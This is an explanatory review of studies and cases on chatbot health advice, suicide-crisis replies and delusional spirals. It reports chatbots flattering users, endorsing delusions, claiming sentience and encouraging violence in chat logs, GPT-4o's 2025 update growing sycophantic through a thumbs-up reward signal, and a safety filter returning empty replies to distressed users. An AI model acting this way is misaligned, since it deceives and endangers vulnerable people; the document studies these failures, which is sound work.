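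The replication also can't show that the advice is safe. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but that is one person's judgement of a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. The physician also disagreed with the original answer key, and did not think that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. Three physicians and clinical guidelines supported the Mount Sinai team's answer, and the team pointed to raised carbon dioxide in the blood as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Only the version with measurements includes that reading, and a patient at home would not have it. If D is still the right answer without that reading, then in every format most of the six models' combined runs on that vignette were wrong.

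Advice to check ketones and go to hospital if they are high also works only if the patient does both. Neither study included patients, so they didn't measure how many people would follow the advice or how many would be harmed.

### Omissions in advice to doctors

Medical advice usually contains several recommendations, and it can go wrong by leaving one out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts omissions as well as harmful suggestions. The 2026 version focuses on 20 notable LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

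The questions came from primary care physicians at Stanford, who had sent them electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned a selection into 100 cases across ten specialties, changing details to protect the patients' identities. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor wanted to know whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable.

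For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The benchmark counts an error as potentially severe, meaning it could seriously harm the patient, only if the answer leaves out an action that all three rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1. An LLM compares each answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

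Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical search tools had the lowest rates. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that among general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at about 24.5%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also scored a doctor who does nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated.

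No patient received any of this advice. The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the chatbot's answer as a complete plan. In practice, a doctor might order an obvious blood test even if the chatbot didn't mention it. The automatic grading is also strict, and often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Wu and colleagues say that the figures are not rates of real clinical events.

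The omissions still matter because they are hard to notice. A doctor can see that a proposed drug is wrong for the patient, but nothing in an incomplete answer shows that a test is missing. The models also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the recommendations, so a doctor who describes the same problem slightly differently may get a less complete plan.

Klaus and MacCarthy apply these rates to members of the public who ask chatbots for advice, but the benchmark can't support that. Patients may be less able than doctors to fill in a missing step, which would make the danger greater. But many of their questions are simpler than those a doctor sends to a specialist, and either effect could be larger.

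Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, who wrote plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians often left out its good recommendations and still scored below many models working alone. Participants in the Oxford trial also dropped correct suggestions, but Wu's participants were practising doctors. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or GPT-5.4's. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final decision, even when the person using the model is an expert.

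### Questions from the public

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) used questions much closer to what the public asks. The researchers selected 222 common search-engine questions about diagnosis or treatment, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and entered each into the public websites of four chatbots. Nearly all the answers date from September to December 2024. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1). Newer models have since surpassed all four.

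Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was as good as a written reply from a board-certified specialist. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's. They called an answer unsafe if some part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe (about 11 answers), compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama (about 29 each).

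The physicians could also mark an answer down for omissions. One example in their instructions was an answer about a child's fever that didn't say a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A parent who doesn't know that rule can't tell that it is missing. Physicians could also mark an answer down for not asking a necessary question, such as whether a patient with "period bleeding" had already gone through menopause.

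Only one physician judged each question, so Draelos and colleagues could not check how often a second physician would have agreed. Their figures of 5% to 13% describe the chatbots available in late 2024. They can't be compared directly with NOHARM's percentages to show progress, because the questions, the people asking them and the definitions of an error all differ.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

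There is much less research on whether people follow wrong advice than on the advice itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues, which found that people were as likely to pursue an LLM's medical advice when it was poor as when it was good. Being willing to follow advice does not mean that someone will act on it or be harmed by it.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a real injury. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

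The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. By his account to his doctors, he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was well without antipsychotic medication two weeks after leaving.

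The injury is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They think the man used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and that the suggestion probably concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct for the question he typed and dangerous only when he applied it to food. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

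A single case can show that this kind of harm is possible and give developers something specific to fix, but it can't show how often such harm happens. It also can't show that the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since he already wanted to experiment on himself and had an extremely restrictive diet. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working to reduce such risks and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

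Chatbots now seem to handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. He also asked them five common health questions and found that the remaining problem was what the answers left out. This was one writer's informal test, but omissions were also the main problem in NOHARM.

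Some individual stories describe benefits too. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with the decision not to let a man sleep through his symptoms. Draelos and colleagues list other cases from news reports and social media, including a man with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue who reportedly went to an emergency department on ChatGPT's advice. They also list an elderly man who delayed getting care for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode, after ChatGPT wrongly reassured him. These stories cannot show whether chatbots prevent more injuries than they cause, because nobody knows how many cases of either kind go unreported.

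Harm from chatbot advice may be harder to count than benefit. A family that believes a chatbot saved someone has good reason to tell people, but after a death, as Draelos and colleagues point out, relatives are unlikely to search the patient's chat history for bad advice. The man with bromide poisoning survived and told his doctors he had used ChatGPT, yet they still could not find out exactly what advice he had received.

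## What do chatbots do when a user is suicidal?

The quality of a reply about a rash depends mainly on the information in it. A suicidal person needs more than information from a conversation, and crisis counsellors train to meet that need.

### What a counsellor does and what the software does

A counsellor who suspects that a caller is suicidal asks outright. A 2014 research review by Dazzi and colleagues found no sign that asking plants the idea, though many people fear it will. The counsellor then tries to judge how immediate the danger is by asking whether the caller has a plan and a time in mind, has attempted suicide before, and has anyone or anything that keeps them going. Throughout, the counsellor keeps talking with the caller and tries to reduce their distress. They may write a safety plan together, a short list of warning signs, things that have helped before and people to ring.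 If the caller needs more help, the counsellor can stay on the line until someone else takes over.

Chatbot products usually use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score the user's messages for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the software may switch the conversation to a more cautious model and show a helpline number. A few products can then alert a person.

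The model that writes the reply could in principle ask everything a counsellor asks, but it usually cannot act on the answers. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-Bench* that general-purpose chatbots usually cannot verify who or where a user is, contact local services or confirm that help arrived.

### Where the sequence breaks

People often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the user mentioned having just lost a job, then asked a factual question that was clearly relevant to suicide. GPT-4o simply answered the question.

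Danger can also build up over many messages. Someone may mention a break-up on Monday, heavier drinking on Wednesday and feeling like a burden on Friday, and a classifier that scores each message separately may flag none of them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had let through content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated it less serious than it was. The company was also looking for ways to make a warning in one chat affect the next.

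The same post described safeguards weakening in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's own rules. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new test of difficult long conversations, which OpenAI wrote and scored itself.

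*Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* describes a 2023 test of 25 counselling chatbots from FlowGPT, a site where people share them. In the slower of two simulations, the chatbots on average first suggested talking to a human after the simulated user's statements had reached the equivalent of moderate depression. They insisted on it and ended the conversation only at the most severe point on the scale. Even a well-timed referral can fail, because the user may feel sent away.

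Later models still did this to some extent. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Santos and colleagues, in which few of six leading LLMs consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, whereas a counsellor would become more likely to.

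### Two tests from 2025

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots a series of increasingly serious messages adapted from a standard suicide-risk questionnaire. None met the criteria for an adequate response. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of eleven studies, also highlights this result. About half of the 29 met a relaxed standard. Many didn't give a usable emergency number, a fault that was easy to fix.

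The other test came from RAND, a US research institute. Ryan McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to grade 30 questions about suicide on a five-step scale of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions and never to the very-high-risk ones. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not correspond to the clinicians' grades.

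A counsellor's judgement matters most for questions in the middle of the scale. A chatbot that refuses to answer someone worried about a friend withholds useful advice, but the same refusal might be right for another user who typed the same words. McBain told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship, and that innocuous conversations can change direction.

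Developers have since replaced the models in the RAND study. A more lasting limit is that the study recorded whether a chatbot answered a single question directly, so it could not show whether the chatbot would have asked about the user's safety and kept talking.

### The 2026 models

Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in longer conversations. They ran 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting through the same 200 invented cases, 40 of which involved no risk. The others involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes together. GPT-4o played the patient for up to 20 turns and could reveal the danger gradually. It also marked the transcripts, and its marks matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items they compared.

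Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 96.1 on a 100-point scale combining clinical judgement with how thoroughly the model explored suicide risk. The weakest configuration scored 52.4. Almost every configuration scored near the maximum for clinical judgement. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, because weaker models replied supportively but left out essential questions.

Instructions to behave like a therapist helped in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and hurt in 37. Extra reasoning helped in 9 of 30 and hurt in 21. The average changes were small, but the reasoning result is relevant to one of OpenAI's safeguards. In September 2025 the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The K-Bench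 comparison suggests that a developer shouldn't count on extra reasoning to make a crisis reply safer, but it covers reasoning settings within one model, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's switch between models was a mistake.

Results were less favourable in a second test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and finalised a checklist for each conversation, though an LLM had drafted most of the checklists. Three LLM judges then decided which items the model's final reply satisfied, with more important items worth more points. The median model earned 71.4% of the available points, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%.

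| What the checklist asked for | Median model | Best model on that item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give practical routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer row deserves little weight because the drafting software put a disclaimer item on every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. In the rest of the table, models avoided harm more reliably than they helped. When a model met every item for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item about practical help 35.3% of the time.

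That gap is less serious than it sounds. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help. If the sample is typical, models recognised the crisis but offered no route in about 2% of cases (35.3% × 5.5%). In about another 4%, the route appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the last reply.

The models also did no better as the danger became more urgent. One deployed model sometimes returned nothing. Its safety filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored these empty responses as successes.

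The results of these two benchmarks differ less than their headline scores suggest. K-Bench left safety planning and referral out of the score if a conversation reached its 20-turn limit before the model got to them. DistressBench scored the final reply and counted anything missing against it, and the missing items were often about practical help. A model can therefore be good at assessing how much danger someone is in but not finish the next step, such as safety planning or referral.

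DistressBench is itself biased towards long replies. The top-ranked model typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell to seventh after a simple adjustment for length. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that their scores track clinicians' overall view of a reply, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse care.

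When the researchers showed models a complete reply next to their own incomplete one, the models usually chose their own and often produced arguments for leaving the item out. Some of those arguments may be sound, since a reply that lists three services and a safety plan may be too much for a person who has only begun to talk.

Neither benchmark involved people in crisis, and both tested models through developer interfaces, without all the banners, memory and alerts of a finished product. These features can help or fail independently of the model. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, for example, worked inconsistently.

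### What people in a crisis wanted

Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. They recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, in May and June 2025. About two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT. Four described active suicidal thoughts; most of the others had fallen out with someone, felt an existing condition getting worse or felt overwhelmed by life in general.

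Roughly a third said they had no professional or friend available at the time. A third feared that people would judge them, and others did not want to be a burden. One said that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". They wanted someone to talk to immediately and on their own terms, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation.

The sample probably makes chatbots look better than they are, because people who value AI support have more reason to answer such a survey, and people who died after a conversation cannot answer it. Only four respondents were suicidal, so the survey also provides little evidence about the most dangerous cases. But it shows why a helpline number alone may achieve so little. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one.

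Many respondents turned to another person afterwards. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates, who thought human contact was essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should prepare the user to seek that contact while reducing the immediate danger. By that standard, helping someone work out what to text a friend may be more useful than reminding them of a hotline again.

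### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users, The Decoder reports.

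OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The filing also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

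Both sides could be right about what is in the transcripts, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and, between those messages, said things that a counsellor never would. If the figure of 100 is accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and nothing in the product at the time made those signs lead to a call to a parent. This does not settle whether ChatGPT caused the death.

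The family's claims include strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A court may therefore have to decide how safe an ordinary customer would expect ChatGPT to be.

The court has not yet resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's review of such cases. In early 2026 a California court combined the case with similar ones, and in August the judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October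 and expect them to join the combined cases.

In September 2025, after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that alert parents to signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account. In October, it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On the company's own set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although across the mental health tests they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

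In May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to adults with a feature called Trusted Contact, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user nominates another adult, who has to accept. If the monitoring software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice. The notice gives the general reason for concern but no chat text.

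### How many alerts would be right?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentage. If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

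The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warns that it may change significantly as those methods improve. The estimate also isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate that 12.8 million US adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

Their share is still tiny, which makes automatic alerts hard to get right. Suppose that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the users who are at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of those who are not. Both figures are invented, and generous. Among a million users, 0.15% or 1,500 are at risk:

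| | At risk (1,500) | Not at risk (998,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| No alert | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector would send 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so 11.9% of its alerts would be correct. With 800 million users, it would send about 9 million alerts a week, 8 million of them false, and would miss 120,000 people.

A detector with 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity would raise the share of correct alerts to 57%. But developers usually reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, which also misses more people at risk.

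If the first detector's alerts went straight to the police, officers would visit seven people who were not at risk for every one who was. Such visits can end in involuntary detention and occasionally in violence. Even a correct alert would not always justify a visit, because many people who write about suicide are in no immediate danger. Vowels and colleagues note that clinicians predict later attempts better than chance, but that no available method is precise enough to predict them for an individual. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It later planned an exception for minors in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

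A false alarm to a relative is less dangerous but can still do harm, and even a justified alert may reach the wrong relative. Distress over a relationship had triggered 40% of the crises that Ajmani and colleagues studied, and the other person was often someone the respondent would normally have turned to for support. In one case, it was a boyfriend who was the respondent's only support.

Trusted Contact avoids some of this by letting the user choose the person and having staff check each alert. But checking 9 million alerts a week, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so the feature can work only if few people enrol or the software flags far fewer of them than the detector in the example. It also depends on users naming somebody in advance. People who turn to a chatbot because they fear being judged or being a burden may be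 the least willing to do that.

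## Can a chatbot strengthen delusions and other harmful beliefs?

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, such as believing that the neighbours are spying on them. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Since 2025, journalists and lawsuits have described people who became deluded over weeks of talking to a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", although it is not a diagnosis.

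### How a conversation could feed a belief

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's statements. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and keep reinforcing it. With a man who suspects his neighbours, the process might go like this:

1. The man mentions that the neighbours seem to be watching him.
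2. The model affirms this, because the people who rated replies during its training tended to prefer agreement. It may also elaborate, for example by suggesting what the neighbours want.
3. The man feels understood and returns with more evidence, such as a car that is always parked outside.
4. The model's earlier agreement is now part of the text it works from, so a reply that takes the spying for granted fits better than one that questions it.
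5. The man spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who could have told him whose car it is.

A friend might also agree at first, but can see the street for themselves and may eventually get worried. If a chatbot disagrees, the user can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar loops in other conditions. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a door handle has contaminated them, and the chatbot says they are fine. This relieves them briefly but makes them more likely to ask again. Someone in a manic state describes a plan that leaves no time for sleep, gets an enthusiastic reply and sleeps even less. The same reassurance or enthusiasm would help many other people.

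Careful reasoning may not fully protect a user from false beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives her new physics theory a 10% chance of being right, and that honest experts praise right theories four times as often as wrong ones. Independent praise from each expert would multiply her odds by four, so praise from three would raise her estimate to 88%. A chatbot that praises every theory gives her no evidence, but if she treats each reply as independent praise from an expert, three replies will also raise her estimate to 88%.

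Warning a user about sycophancy would help, but Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that it does not remove the danger. In their mathematical model, even a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic can become confident of something false, because the chatbot's praise might still be honest. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims did not remove the effect either, since it can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

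### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with reward signals that score answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

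The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because sycophantic answers are meant to please users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

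The episode is good evidence that an ordinary change in training can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic within days. OpenAI did not report that anyone became deluded because of the change. The rollback only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, whose sycophancy OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time.

### The audit of 810 simulated conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how nine chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They published a preprint in February 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

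Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky or becoming close to the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot, in conversations of up to ten turns. Another LLM scored every exchange from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, producing more than 90,000 ratings.

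Overall risk was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for the Grok models. The other models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B.

Risk tended to build up over the conversation, and it rose fastest with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some became risky after the first turn, and some got worse gradually. In others, the chatbot's replies became concerning and then improved. A test that scores only the first reply would miss much of this.

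The journal's *Peer Review File* contains several objections to the first version. When a conversation ended early, the researchers carried its last score forward to turn ten. Because the simulated user could stop after drawing out a serious failure, one bad reply might count several times and make the average rise look steeper. A reviewer also noted that Claude, as the judge, rated Claude's replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. That makes Claude's first place somewhat less certain.

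The same reviewer pointed out that rising risk does not prove there is a loop, because a model might keep getting worse whatever the user says. The reviewer suggested changing an early message to see whether the rest of the conversation changed, and the researchers did a version of this for the published study. Replacing one concerning early reply made the later exchanges safer, according to the University of Oxford, where some of the team work. This is the audit's best evidence for a loop, but an LLM played the user, and a frightened person might not calm down as readily.

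For the revision, 27 clinicians also gave 491 ratings of individual exchanges. They found most of the simulated users' messages realistic. Their ratings of the chatbots' replies correlated only moderately with the LLM judge's (0.49), but the correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was even lower (0.41). The scores are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of conversations than for judging any single reply. The University of Oxford also warns that the audit deliberately put chatbots under pressure and does not estimate how often they behave this way in ordinary use.

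### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their families provided the logs. Many participants came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

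An LLM labelled every message using 28 categories that the researchers developed by reading the logs. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One person started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

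Conversations continued for about twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. These expressions may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

The researchers also checked 82 messages by hand in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only about one in six cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill the company's staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

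These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group. GPT-4o may have been just as flattering to millions of people who stayed well. If so, sycophancy alone would not explain why these 19 became unwell. The researchers also had no medical records for them.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same set of messages to study how chatbots and users influenced each other. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer.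 Over whole conversations, the largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply on average. This last result fits the fourth step in the example of the man and his neighbours.

The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it did not. But it relies on the order of events, and something outside the chat could produce the same order. For example, a person who is becoming ill and sleeping badly may write stranger messages each night, while the chatbot echoes them. The echoes would then help predict the person's later messages without having caused them. The labels were also rough, as human raters judged that about a third of the user messages they checked that the LLM had labelled delusional were not.

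### Danish psychiatric notes

Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the medical notes of every patient who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. There were more than 10 million notes on 53,974 patients. They found the words "chatbot" or "ChatGPT", or one of 20 misspellings, in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidality or self-harm, and five eating disorders.

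The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure measures how often chatbots harm patients. The 0.07% counts every patient whose notes don't mention a chatbot as unharmed, although nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. The 30% leaves out the many patients who probably used chatbots without telling their doctor, and staff may be more likely to write about chatbot use when it worries them.

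The search would also have missed patients whose notes mentioned only Gemini or "AI", and people who became ill but never reached these services. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, called the cases the tip of the iceberg. He also said that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise in such notes.

The notes can also make chatbots seem responsible for harm they did not cause. The researchers counted cases in which the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion, so the 38 could include a patient whose existing paranoia had shifted from the television to ChatGPT. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

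### Cause, trigger or new subject?

People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients have had delusions about radio and television. Some researchers think chatbots may likewise feature in the delusions of people who would have become ill anyway. Others think chatbots trigger episodes in people already at risk, or cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

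*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of LLMs, concludes that the published cases cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that an unusually high proportion of the reported cases are first episodes. This does not establish that chatbots make healthy people ill, because a first episode can follow years of unnoticed risk, and a breakdown in someone with no psychiatric history is more likely to make the news.

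Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot had contributed to the patient's deterioration and affected their engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) put more weight on the nature of the conversation. They argue that a chatbot sounds like someone who understands and remembers, although nobody is there, and that a lonely or distressed user may explain the mismatch by deciding that the real person inside is being suppressed. They do not call chatbots a primary cause either.

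The three explanations predict different things if chatbots become more sycophantic:

| Role of the chatbot | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cause | More people develop psychosis, including some who were not at risk |
| Trigger | People already at risk become ill or relapse sooner |
| New subject | Episodes are as frequent as before, but more of the delusions are about AI |

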